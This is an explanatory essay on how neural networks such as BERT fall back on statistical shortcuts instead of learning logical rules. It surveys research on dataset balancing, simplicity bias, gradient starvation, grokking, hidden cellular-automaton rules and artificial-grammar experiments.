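Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to statistics that follow from the logic. The simplest is the number of clauses in a puzzle. Adding a clause can create new proofs but cannot invalidate existing ones, because every step of an old proof is still valid. Other things being equal, a query is therefore more likely to be provable in a puzzle with many clauses.

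A tiny version shows how strong this effect can be. Take three adjectives, A, B and Q, where A is a fact and Q is the query. There are six possible clauses with one condition each: A→B, A→Q, B→A, B→Q, Q→A and Q→B. The query is provable if the puzzle includes A→Q, or both A→B and B→Q. For puzzles that contain a random selection of the six clauses, counting the possibilities gives these chances:

| Number of clauses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
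|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Q is provable | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

If each number of clauses is equally common, someone who answers "yes" whenever there are three or more clauses will be right 85% of the time without reading them. Someone who always answers "yes" would be right 58% of the time.

The RP puzzles follow the same pattern. The query is provable in 49.9% of those with 38 clauses and 92.7% of those with 80. Other statistics also help predict the answer, because more facts give more starting points for a proof and clauses with more conditions are harder to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues measure the second effect by the average number of adjectives per clause, counting each fact as a clause with one adjective. They argue that countless other statistics are also predictive, including combinations of these and some too complicated for a person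 to think of.

These statistics follow from the logic, but how strongly they correlate with the answer, and even in which direction, can depend on how the puzzles are generated. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) measured these correlations in their own RP and LP puzzles, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. The number of clauses correlated with the answer "provable" at 0.28 in RP and 0.42 in LP. The number of facts correlated with it at 0.12 in RP but −0.17 in LP, so LP puzzles with more facts tended to have fewer provable queries. Adding a fact to a fixed puzzle can never make its query unprovable, but a generator may vary other things along with the number of facts. A network that had learned how these statistics relate to the answer in RP would therefore make mistakes on LP, which fits the table.

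### The cost of balancing

If BERT was using the number of clauses, removing that clue from the training data should help. Zhang and colleagues discarded puzzles until, for each number of clauses up to 80, half of the queries were provable. They also kept each number of clauses as common as before, which meant discarding most of the puzzles. In one sample, only about 170 of the 2,322 puzzles with 80 clauses had unprovable queries, so a balanced set could keep just 339. To end up with a dataset of the original size, they had to generate ten times as many puzzles, or 5.6 million. Balancing up to 110 clauses would have taken over a hundred times as many.

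At depth 6, BERT trained on the balanced puzzles scored 68.1% on LP, up from 57.3%. The clue had evidently been lowering the score, although much of the failure remained. The original network, trained on ordinary RP, fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when tested on balanced puzzles. The researchers say that only its use of the clause count can explain this fall. That seems too strong, because the network trained on balanced puzzles also did worse on them than on ordinary RP (94.4% against 97.0%). The balanced puzzles are therefore probably a little harder, which could account for some, but not all, of the original network's 7.2-point fall.

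Balancing several statistics at once costs much more. Suppose that a share $p$ of the puzzles in some group are provable, with $p$ above one half. A balanced group of the original size needs half its puzzles to be unprovable, but only a share $1-p$ of the generated ones are. The designer must therefore generate

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many puzzles. The more closely a combination of statistics predicts the answer, the closer $p$ is to 1 and the faster $k$ grows. Zhang and colleagues give an example that adds one statistic at a time:

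| Puzzles in the group | Share provable | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| Also 2.65 to 2.75 adjectives per clause | 97.5% | 20.0 times |
| Also 58 clauses | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These are lower bounds, because they cover only one setting of each statistic, and other settings may be more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all the statistics at once is infeasible.

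Their estimate applies to balancing by throwing puzzles away, and there are less wasteful methods. Vompa and Tammet instead altered each puzzle just enough to reverse its answer. To make a provable query unprovable, they removed clauses or facts that the proof needed and added others that did not restore it. To make an unprovable query provable, they added a clause that completed a proof and removed another with the same conclusion. This cut the correlation between the number of clauses and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019 while only doubling the amount of data. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar approach for test puzzles, keeping a clause that leads to the query but breaking the proof at one point.

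The altered puzzles also contain clues. In the altered half, the answer's correlation with the number of clauses was −0.247, and the near-zero figure appears only when the two halves are combined. Vompa and Tammet point out that a network able to tell original puzzles from altered ones could still use the clue in each half. The correlation with the number of clauses that have the query as their conclusion was still 0.131, down from 0.486.

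When Vompa and Tammet removed most of the clues in this way, the accuracy of small transformers they had trained only to give the answer fell from 87.9% to 55.7% on RP, the source of the training puzzles. The networks may have been relying almost entirely on the statistics and found no other way to solve the puzzles, or they may have failed because the altered puzzles make training harder in general.

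Even when surface statistics don't help predict the answer, functions other than the rule can fit the examples. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore et al., 2025) gives the example of comparing two numbers written with $m$ binary digits each. One function answers "yes" if the first number is greater than or equal to the second, and the other only if it is strictly greater. If the numbers are random, both functions answer "yes" about half the time, and they disagree only when the numbers are equal, which has probability $2^{-m}$. With twenty digits, that probability is less than one in a million, so a held-out test of 10,000 examples would have about a 1% chance of including an equal pair.

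György and colleagues prove a general result about pairs like this. Let $q$ be the probability that two functions disagree on a random input. The chance that $n$ training examples all miss the inputs where they disagree is $(1-q)^n$, which is at least $1-nq$. This is at least one half if $n$ is no more than $1/(2q)$. When the examples miss all these inputs, the training data are the same for both functions, so the learner returns the same answer for both and must be wrong for at least one. Its chances of failure on the two functions therefore add up to at least one half, so at least one of those chances is one quarter or more. For twenty-digit numbers, this applies to any learner with up to about 524,000 examples. A learner that happens to prefer the right function will succeed, but only because of its inductive bias.

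### How much of the rule BERT had learned

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason". They argue that a network that had learned the correct function would do well on both sources, since the function is the same for both. This shows that neither network had learned the rule completely, but not that they had learned nothing of it. The two networks differ a good deal in how much of it they had learned.

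The network trained on RP scored at least 99.3% on LP puzzles up to depth 2 and 96.0% at depth 3, then fell to 57.3% at depth 6. A network that could do two or three rounds of forward chaining and guessed after that would produce a similar pattern, and so might one whose shortcuts happened to work on shallow LP puzzles. Zhang and colleagues note that the network's accuracy was never quite 100%, even on shallow RP puzzles, and attribute this to its use of statistics, which almost never determine an answer completely. But a network that followed the right procedure with occasional errors would also fall slightly short of 100%, so these scores don't show how much of the rule the network had learned.

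The network trained on LP failed much more clearly. On RP puzzles, its accuracy fell to 66.9% at depth 1, where a proof takes a single step, and to 53.0% at depth 2, then rose to 69.2% at depth 6. If it had been applying the rule but could only carry out a limited number of steps, deeper puzzles should have been harder for it. The rise suggests that it was using some property of the puzzles that predicts the answer better in deep RP puzzles than in shallow ones. This network had better held-out scores than the other, with 99.0% at depth 6 against 95.5%, so a researcher choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the network that transferred worse.

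Puzzles that a source almost never produces have almost no effect on training or on the held-out score. A network can therefore do well on a source that covers the whole problem space without having learned to reason, which Zhang and colleagues call a paradox.

### Larger models and written steps

BERT is an old and fairly small model, and it had to answer each puzzle in a single pass through its layers. Current language models usually write out intermediate steps before answering, and they largely avoid this failure, at least on puzzles of moderate size.

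György and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a transformer on RP puzzles whose answers came with a written record of forward chaining, one new fact at a time. It scored 100% on RP and 99.9% on LP, although its training data included no LP puzzles. Their puzzles were smaller than the original ones, with at most 20 adjectives and 40 clauses, but went to the same depth. Accuracy probably improved because each step only requires finding a clause whose conditions are all among the facts known so far, and the total number of clauses is little help with that. The training data also spelled out the correct procedure, so the experiment shows that a transformer can learn the rule almost perfectly from worked solutions, but is weaker evidence that it could do so from questions and answers alone.

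Vompa and Tammet repeated the comparison on puzzles with up to 30 adjectives, using small eight-layer transformers trained on RP. The best version had three changes: its training data included the altered puzzles, it had access to the whole puzzle at once, and each layer had an extra processing stage. These are the accuracies for puzzles up to depth 6, the greatest depth in training.

| Way of answering | RP | LP |
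|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 87.9% | 56.8% |
| Write out the steps | 95.4% | 81.1% |
| Write out the steps, best version | 99.9% | 97.5% |

The best version was less reliable outside the range of its training. At depths 7 to 12 it scored 88.5% on LP, and when those deeper puzzles could also have up to 60 adjectives, it scored 61.9%. Direct answering can also work. When Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to as many as 128 in networks trained on both ways of answering, direct answers became about as accurate as written-out ones on LP puzzles up to depth 6.

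They also tested open models with about 30 billion parameters, without special training on the puzzles. When these models had to answer directly, they did no better than chance on LP from depth 2 onwards, so size alone had not solved the problem. One of them, Qwen 3, could apply the rule when it wrote out its steps, scoring above 90% on both sources.

Models can also find the right procedure without seeing worked examples of it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies transformers trained on puzzles that require following a chain of links, using reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. The trained transformer solved every test puzzle, including puzzles more complex than any in its training, by following the chain link by link. The paper's theory requires the training data to include enough simple puzzles, so success depends on the source of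 the examples as well as the training method.

Longer proofs are still difficult for language models. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested several advanced models on yes-or-no logic questions of increasing depth. Most models' accuracy fell sharply after depth 10. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 and then declined, while Claude Opus 4.7 was close to chance at depth 22. Newer models from the same companies have since replaced both. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found similarly abrupt failures in earlier models as puzzles about graphs and proofs became more complex. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), which used 23 million logical statements, models trained to write out their reasoning generalised well on tasks with many different statements and short proofs. On tasks with fewer statements and longer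 proofs, they did worse than models that answered directly.

A drop in accuracy on deeper puzzles is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the drop from RP to LP. A model that applies the rule correctly but has a 1% chance of a slip at each step will get about 18% of twenty-step proofs wrong. Zhang and colleagues compared RP and LP puzzles of the same depth, so the number of steps cannot explain why their network scored 95.5% on RP and 57.3% on LP.

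## Whether training finds the rule or its statistics

BERT did not learn the rule in SimpleLogic, even though Zhang and colleagues had proved that the network was large enough to represent it. Evidence is mixed on how typical this is. Networks often learn the easiest cue and little else, but they have also learned rules, including in one case where every prediction based on similarity would have been wrong.

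### How an easy cue crowds out the rule

If a network can pick up a property of the input with small changes to its starting parameters, gradient descent will use that property early to reduce the loss. A property that requires several layers to work together takes longer to learn, and by then the easier property may already account for most of the answers.

Suppose a network gives each example a score $m$, which is positive when its answer is right and grows with its confidence. The usual loss for a yes-or-no task, called cross-entropy, is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The strength of the example's push on the parameters is proportional to the slope of this loss, which has size

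$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The push falls from 0.5 when the network favors neither answer on an example ($m=0$) to 0.0067, about 75 times weaker, when the score reaches 5.

If every non-palindrome in the palindrome task is a palindrome with its last letter changed, comparing the first and last letters is enough to classify every example. A network that starts making this comparison soon does well on all its training examples, so further training does little to make it compare the inner pairs. If the non-palindromes are random strings, some have matching outer letters. The network keeps misclassifying these, and training on those errors continues to move it towards comparing the inner pairs. An easy cue is therefore most likely to keep a network from learning the rule when the cue almost never fails in training.

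Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a mathematical account of this process. They took its name from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which describes how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. A feature is a property of the input that a network can use. Let $z_2$ be the trained network's response to one feature, and let $s_1$ be the strength of another, which is roughly how much small parameter changes can exploit it. The other feature starves the first if making it stronger lowers the final response:

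$$\frac{dz_2}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens when two features overlap slightly and differ in strength, with the stronger one suppressing learning of the weaker. Their proof treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters, which is a good approximation only for extremely wide networks. They saw the same effect in an ordinary two-layer network trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. It used both horizontal and vertical position until the researchers shifted the points slightly, making horizontal position barely sufficient by itself. The network then ignored vertical position, and neither longer training nor several standard adjustments changed this.

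They also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network could fit the book perfectly by learning chess or by following the arrows. In their view, learning the arrows is a problem only because the arrows leave nothing to push the network towards learning chess.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how far simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions, goes. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes using that feature alone.

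In one task that Shah and colleagues designed, each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated them. Each of the other 49 numbers also determined the class, but the classes alternated across five bands of values, so separating them took four thresholds. Several kinds of network learned the task perfectly. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the other 49 numbers between examples, so that they no longer indicated the class, the networks' predictions didn't change. Shuffling the first number reduced accuracy to chance. The networks relied on the first number alone even when there were 249 others.

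When the researchers removed the simple number, the same kinds of network learned the bands from the same number of examples and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex numbers were not too hard to learn.

In a further experiment, the simple number could give at most 95% accuracy, while the complex ones (now with seven bands) still gave 100%. The networks continued to rely on the simple number and scored about 95% on held-out examples. They scored at least 98% on the training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the cases where the simple number failed instead of learning the bands. The held-out test revealed that something was missing, but it would not have done so in the original task, where every feature was perfectly reliable.

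The researchers found the same pattern with pictures. Each picture had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. Zeros always appeared with cars, and ones with trucks. Four image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when trained on vehicles alone. But *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that favouring the strongest components of a network's parameters can find networks that do use the vehicles in this task.

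Shah and colleagues designed these tasks to separate simple features from complex ones, but real data rarely separate them so clearly. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained on ordinary photographs that labels a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. A network can learn to tell classes apart using any feature that separates them, and texture is often sufficient.

Pezeshki and colleagues tried to counteract starvation on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that relies on shape alone can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training batch and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, while one trained on grey versions of the pictures scored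 73.0%.

Colour was the better guide in training, so it is not surprising that the network used it. The remedy penalises large scores so that confident answers based on one feature don't stop the network from learning others, and it raised test accuracy to 68.4%. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers had access to the test data when they chose the settings. The network had now learned the shapes as well, but it had still learned the colours, as shown by its accuracy of just 9.4% on coloured pictures with no digit, the same as the ordinary network's.

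### What decides which function wins

The order in which networks learn is fairly well established. *Position* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports that they first learn differences between the averages of the classes, then how pairs of measurements vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. Language models learn early which word tends to follow which. The review cautions that the underlying bias may be towards the most frequent patterns in the training data, and that patterns with simple descriptions may be more frequent because of nature or the way people collect data.

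*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that, in a simplified model, shortcut features still contribute more to the output after training has finished, although a feature learned early need not remain dominant. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that learns one feature at a time, starting with the most prominent. The transformer's loss stays level, then drops suddenly each time it learns a new feature.

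The training method also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) explains that, in a simplified linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest components of the data first, while spectral gradient descent finishes learning the weakest first and loses this form of simplicity bias. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that computing each update from all the training data favours shortcuts, while using small random batches favours features that are always correct. This can't hold for every task, because Shah and colleagues tried a range of batch sizes on the task with the unreliable simple number, and the networks never learned the bands.

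Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory that predicts when a network will switch from one feature to another. They compare learning to sending someone the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender must first describe a function $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and then correct its mistakes and uncertainty, which takes an average of $D(p)$ bits per example. For $N$ examples, the total is

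$$L(p) + N \times D(p)$$

A shortcut has a low $L$ but a higher $D$. With few examples it is cheaper overall, and with many examples the rule is. The two costs are equal when

$$N = \frac{L(\text{rule}) - L(\text{shortcut})}{D(\text{shortcut}) - D(\text{rule})}$$

For the forty-letter palindromes, if the non-palindromes are random, encoding the labels takes about 0.1 bits per example when only the five outermost pairs are checked. If the full rule took 1,000 bits more to describe than this check, it would give the shorter total description after about 9,900 examples. But if the designer makes every non-palindrome by flipping the last letter of a palindrome, checking the outermost pair predicts every label, and no amount of data would make the full rule's total description shorter.

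To test the theory, Marty and colleagues used a version of the coloured-digit task. They estimated the costs of using shape and colour, predicted how many examples a network would need before it switched from one to the other, and trained networks on datasets of different sizes. They also added a watermark, which predicted the label better than shape did but required the network to memorise many patterns. With few examples, networks relied more on colour than on shape. In the comparison with watermarks, they used shape at intermediate dataset sizes and the watermarks at larger ones. More data can therefore move a network towards the intended feature or away from it. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

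This strongly supports the theory on this task. However, the theory assumes that a network uses one feature at a time, whereas the trained networks moved gradually between features. It also measures a feature's complexity by how many examples networks need to learn it. It can therefore predict which of two features a network will use once researchers have measured both, but it can't predict in advance which rules will be hard to learn.

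### When the rule is the simplest solution

A preference for simple functions helps when the rule is simpler than the alternatives. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on strings of 16 binary digits. The label was the parity of eight of the positions, meaning whether they held an odd or even number of 1s. The networks had to learn both which positions mattered and how they determined the label.

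There are 65,536 such strings, and 8,000 training examples were enough for both a plain network and a transformer to label new ones perfectly. A function that fits the training data could label the tens of thousands of remaining strings in any way, so the networks' inductive bias must have favoured parity. Checking only some of the digits would not have helped, because anyone who knows seven of the eight still has only a 50% chance of guessing the parity. The main alternative was memorisation, and the transformer did memorise when the strings were longer and there was less data. On 18-digit strings with 2,400 examples, it scored 99.3% in training and 53.7% in the test.

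Paren then added easier but less reliable cues. The label always matched the parity of one group of digits, and it matched the parities of five shorter groups 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted nearly all the training data but failed to use the fully reliable group once it had ten or more digits. When the five unreliable groups were at their shortest, this happened only at 14 digits. The same number of examples had been enough to learn a 16-digit parity on its own. The weak cues probably interfered with learning the reliable one, although they also made the strings longer, which makes the right digits harder to find. A continuous supply of new examples helped the plain network but often made the transformer worse.

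### One hundred copies of BERT

If the task and the network's design determined which function training finds, repeating the training would give the same result. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by training 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same parameters from BERT's earlier training on ordinary text. They differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting parameters of the small final layer that gives the answer.

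The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies labeled 6,526 of the 9,815 examples correctly, and all 100 labeled 526 incorrectly.

The researchers then tested the copies on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), whose sentences expose three shortcuts. The first is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. A model using this shortcut would wrongly infer "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor." The second is to assume that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, such as "The actor danced" in "The doctor near the actor danced." The third is to assume that a premise implies any complete grammatical part of it, such as "The artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

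HANS includes sentence pairs where each shortcut gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The largest differences between the copies were on pairs where the first shortcut fails, with scores from 5% to 55%. These pairs come in five types:

| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
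| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The copy that scored 55% had learned something about grammar, even though that score alone looks no better than guessing. Every copy scored at least 93% on pairs where the same shortcut gives the right answer. If a system said "follows" equally often on both kinds of pair, its two scores would add up to 100%. This copy's scores add up to at least 148%, while the worst copy's add up to at most 103%, so the worst copy was barely distinguishing the two kinds of pair. Held-out accuracy showed almost none of this difference.

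All 100 copies failed on passive sentences, whatever their seed, but chance had a large effect on results for the other types. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, so small random differences determine where training ends up. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the copies that did relatively well on these pairs and those that did badly lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space.

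People wrote the MNLI sentences, but seeds can matter just as much when an explicit rule generates the data. McCoy and colleagues describe an experiment in which Weber and colleagues trained 50 copies of a network to replace symbols. Every copy scored above 99% on in-distribution examples, but on the most variable out-of-distribution test, scores ranged from near zero to over 90%.

### Grokking, when the rule arrives late

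A network that has only memorised its training examples may still learn a more general solution if training continues. In 2022 Power and colleagues described this as grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples rises suddenly, long after training accuracy has peaked. This can happen because training keeps changing the parameters even after the network gets every training example right. The loss still falls as the network becomes more confident in those answers, and it often includes a penalty for large parameters. The gradients from well-fitted examples are small, but their effects can add up over many steps.

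He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, followed this process in transformers that learned 40,000 invented facts and answered questions combining two of them. One such question might ask when Barack's wife was born, which requires one fact about whom he married and another about her year of birth. Training included every fact on its own, but the researchers left 5% of the facts out of the combined training questions and used them in the test questions. The network fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps, but its accuracy on the test questions became stable only after a million. Someone who stopped training at 100,000 steps would have underestimated what the network could learn from the same data.

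The delay also depended on the data. When He and colleagues added questions that used each reserved fact in both the first and the second position, the network reached the general solution within 300,000 steps. When they added only questions with those facts in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the network was not finding the answer through the connecting fact. They call this "fake grokking". We therefore can't tell what a network has learned from a late rise in accuracy any better than from a high score. Their results apply to transformers that reuse the same parameters in every layer, and they say that standard transformers seem unable to learn this task even with long training.

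### A missing line in a truth table

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) looked for a rule that a network could not have learned by comparing new cases with similar old ones. He used cellular automata, which are rows of cells containing 0 or 1. At each time step, a fixed rule gives every cell a new value based on its own value and those of its neighbours. Under Rule 150, the new value is the XOR of the cell and the two beside it, so it is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1.

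There are eight possible combinations of three cells, so a table with eight entries defines the rule. Gray trained small two-layer transformers to predict how rows of 101 cells would change, but hid one entry. Wherever that combination occurred, at any time step, the network's prediction did not count towards the loss. Suppose the hidden entry is 111:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 011 | 100 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
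|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | hidden (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three combinations most similar to 111 each differ from it in one cell, and they all give 0. Changing one cell always reverses the XOR, so the closest neighbours of any hidden entry have the wrong answer. The three that differ in two cells have the right answer, and the one that differs in all three has the wrong one. Suppose a method lets the other entries vote, with weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for those that differ in one, two and three cells. The votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one are

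$$3w_2 - 3w_1 - w_3$$

If more similar entries have at least as much weight as less similar ones, this can never be positive, so the method can at best tie. Gray proves similar results for several standard methods, including Gaussian processes and random forests. He also gave a random forest the same starting rows and visible answers as the transformer. The forest got every visible case right but at most 0.4% of the hidden ones.

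The transformer had some indirect evidence about the hidden result of 111, because it predicted four time steps in a row, using its predictions for one step to make the next. Take the row 0011100, with more zeros on either side. After one step it becomes 010?010, where the question mark is the hidden result. At the next step, the third cell depends on 1, 0 and the question mark. If the missing value is 1, the third cell becomes 0, and if it is 0, the third cell becomes 1. The true combination is 101, whose result is not hidden, so the training data contain the correct answer, 0. A network that had guessed 0 for the missing value would predict 1 for the third cell, and training on that error would push it to change its guess.

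Gray used an equation solver to confirm that two time steps always contain enough information to work out the hidden values, while one step contains none. Rule D, another rule in the experiment, uses five cells and has 32 entries, eight of which Gray hid.

| Rule and training | Mean accuracy on hidden entries | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule D, four steps, passing on probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
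| Rule D, four steps, rounding to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Rule D, one step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Rule 150, four steps, 50 epochs | 10.6% | 8 of 80 |
| Rule 150, four steps, 220 epochs | 71.5% | 47 of 60 |

The most reliable result is for Rule D, which the proof that similarity fails does not cover. That proof covers Rule 150. For Rule D, always giving the more common hidden answer would score 62.5%. For Rule 150, Gray counts a run as successful if it is right on at least 70% of hidden cases. At 50 epochs, all eight successes came from two of the eight possible hidden entries. The longer training covered the other six. Every run succeeded for four of these, but only three of ten runs succeeded for one of the remaining two and four of ten for the other. Gray reports that for two of the eight entries, training sometimes ended in a consistent alternative rule. As with the copies of BERT,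 the seed could determine which function a network learned.

The runs on Rule D show that gradient descent must also be able to use the evidence to adjust the parameters. Rounding the predictions removed no information from the training data, but it gave gradient descent only a rough guide to how a wrong guess affected later steps, and only one run succeeded. With rounding, 10 of 60 runs on another rule, Rule 30, still found a hidden entry that a vote of its three nearest neighbours would have got wrong.

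For Rule 150, the networks did well on the hidden entry only after their accuracy on visible cases passed about 85%. Before that, their predictions had too many other errors for an error on the hidden entry to stand out. Gray compares this to grokking, but notes that the networks were never shown the hidden answers, so they could not have memorised them first.

### From one success to ordinary training

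Gray's experiment rules out the claim that transformers can only predict new cases from their similarity to training examples, since one reliable success is enough to refute it. He also proves that a single transformer layer can carry out any rule based on a cell and its two neighbours. The trained networks show that gradient descent can find such a rule.

Gray acknowledges that how often this happens in ordinary training is a separate question, but he did try a second task with training closer to that of language models. A transformer learned to identify two operations from numerical examples and write out the calculation one symbol at a time. It saw 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations in training. On the missing pair, its accuracy averaged 41.8%, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity-based method, but ranged from 9.2% to 73.2% depending on which pair was missing. On pairs it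 had seen, it scored 88% to 94%. The ability therefore extended beyond cellular automata, but it was far less reliable on the missing pair than on familiar ones.

The hidden entry also differs from most shortcuts in that a wrong guess about it caused errors at visible cells, and those errors pushed the network towards the right answer. When every non-palindrome has a changed last letter, a network that checks only the outer letters makes no errors that could push it towards the full rule. It might still find the rule, as Paren's networks found parity among the many functions that fit their data, but only if its inductive bias favours the rule over the outer-letter check.

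## Control tasks with the same statistics but no rule

A researcher can try to separate a rule from its statistics by building a control task that has the same statistics but does not come from the rule. A learner that relies on the rule should find the control task harder, while one that relies on the statistics should do about equally well on both tasks. Psychologists made related comparisons to study what people learn from strings of letters, but found it hard to match two sets of strings closely enough.

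### Letter pairs and artificial grammars

From the 1960s on, the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to study strings of letters from an artificial grammar, a set of rules that determines which letters can follow which at each point in a string. One widely used grammar has the letters M, R, T, V and X, and allows strings such as MTTVRX and VXVT. In a typical experiment, people memorise some of these strings, are told that the strings follow rules, and then judge whether new strings follow them too. Most people do better than chance, although they cannot state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously learned the grammar, just as one might conclude from a neural network's accuracy on held-out examples that it has learned a rule.

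Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested the simpler explanation that people learn which letters occur next to each other. Two groups studied 20 strings from the grammar for ten minutes. A third group studied only a list of 51 letter pairs, in which each pair was about as common as in the strings. For example, XV made up 6 of the 82 pairs in the strings, so it appeared four times in the list. Everyone then judged the same 50 new strings twice.

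The groups that had studied strings got 63.3% and 60.2% right, and the group that had studied pairs got 57.2%. But 16 of the 100 judgements were about strings that began with a forbidden letter, and a list of pairs doesn't show which letters can start a string. Without those 16, the people who had studied strings averaged 59.3% and those who had studied pairs averaged 61.0%.

Someone who knew all the permitted first letters and letter pairs, but nothing else about the grammar, would have classified 49 of the 50 test strings correctly. The exception was VRRRM, an ungrammatical string that begins with a permitted letter and contains only permitted pairs.

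In a second experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau included more strings like VRRRM, in which every pair is permitted but one is in the wrong place. They measured performance with a score that does not depend on how readily a person rejects strings:

$$D = \%\text{ of ungrammatical strings rejected} - \%\text{ of grammatical strings rejected}$$

Guessing gives an expected $D$ of zero. People who had studied grammatical strings averaged 19.6 when the ungrammatical strings contained a forbidden pair and 7.0 when they contained a misplaced pair. People who had studied random strings scored about zero on both. The first group had therefore learned a little about position, mostly about the first pair in a string.

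A third experiment tested whether knowledge of pairs could account for the size of people's scores. After studying strings, people rated how sure they were that they had seen each of the 25 possible pairs. Perruchet and Pacteau then simulated a person who rejects any string containing a pair they do not recognise. On the strings with forbidden pairs, the simulated $D$ was 18.5, compared with 19.6 for real judgements. The researchers had adjusted what counted as recognition to bring the number of rejected strings closer to the number people rejected, but this did not determine whether the simulation rejected the right ones.

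Reber had evidence that people's knowledge of pairs reflected more than the strings they had studied. In a 1977 experiment with Lewis, people rearranged scrambled letters into grammatical strings. How often each pair appeared in their answers correlated at 0.72 with its frequency in the grammar, but only at 0.04 with its frequency in the studied strings. Perruchet and Pacteau reply that pair frequencies varied much less in the studied strings, which makes a high correlation harder to obtain. The scrambled letters also came from grammatical strings that people had not studied, so the available letters made the pairs in those strings more likely to appear in the answers.

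### Matching strings on their fragments

Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, argue that anyone who claims people learn more than fragments should control for the frequency of letter pairs and triples. They give the example of Vokey and Brooks, who found that people were more likely to accept a new string if it differed by only one letter from a string they had studied, which suggested that people remember whole strings. When Knowlton and Squire repeated the comparison in 1994 with similar and dissimilar strings whose pairs and triples were equally familiar, the effect disappeared.

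Fragments can also explain some results that seem to require abstract knowledge. As Hahn and Chater discuss, people do slightly better than chance even when the test strings use different letters from the ones they studied. Redington and Chater wrote simple programs that store only fragments and search for a translation of the new letters into the old ones. If a program has stored the pairs VX and XV, it accepts BFBF because B could stand for V and F for X. It rejects BFFB because any translation of FF repeats a letter, and neither stored pair does.

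On the strings from one experiment, people got 60% right with the original letters and 59% with new ones. A program that stored triples got 90% and 68%. A program that stored only pairs got 78% with the original letters but 50% with new ones, so the size of the fragments matters. Redington and Chater argue that good performance with new letters does not show that a person learned the grammar while studying, because the person might work out during the test how the new letters correspond to the old ones. They do not claim that people use the same procedures as these programs.

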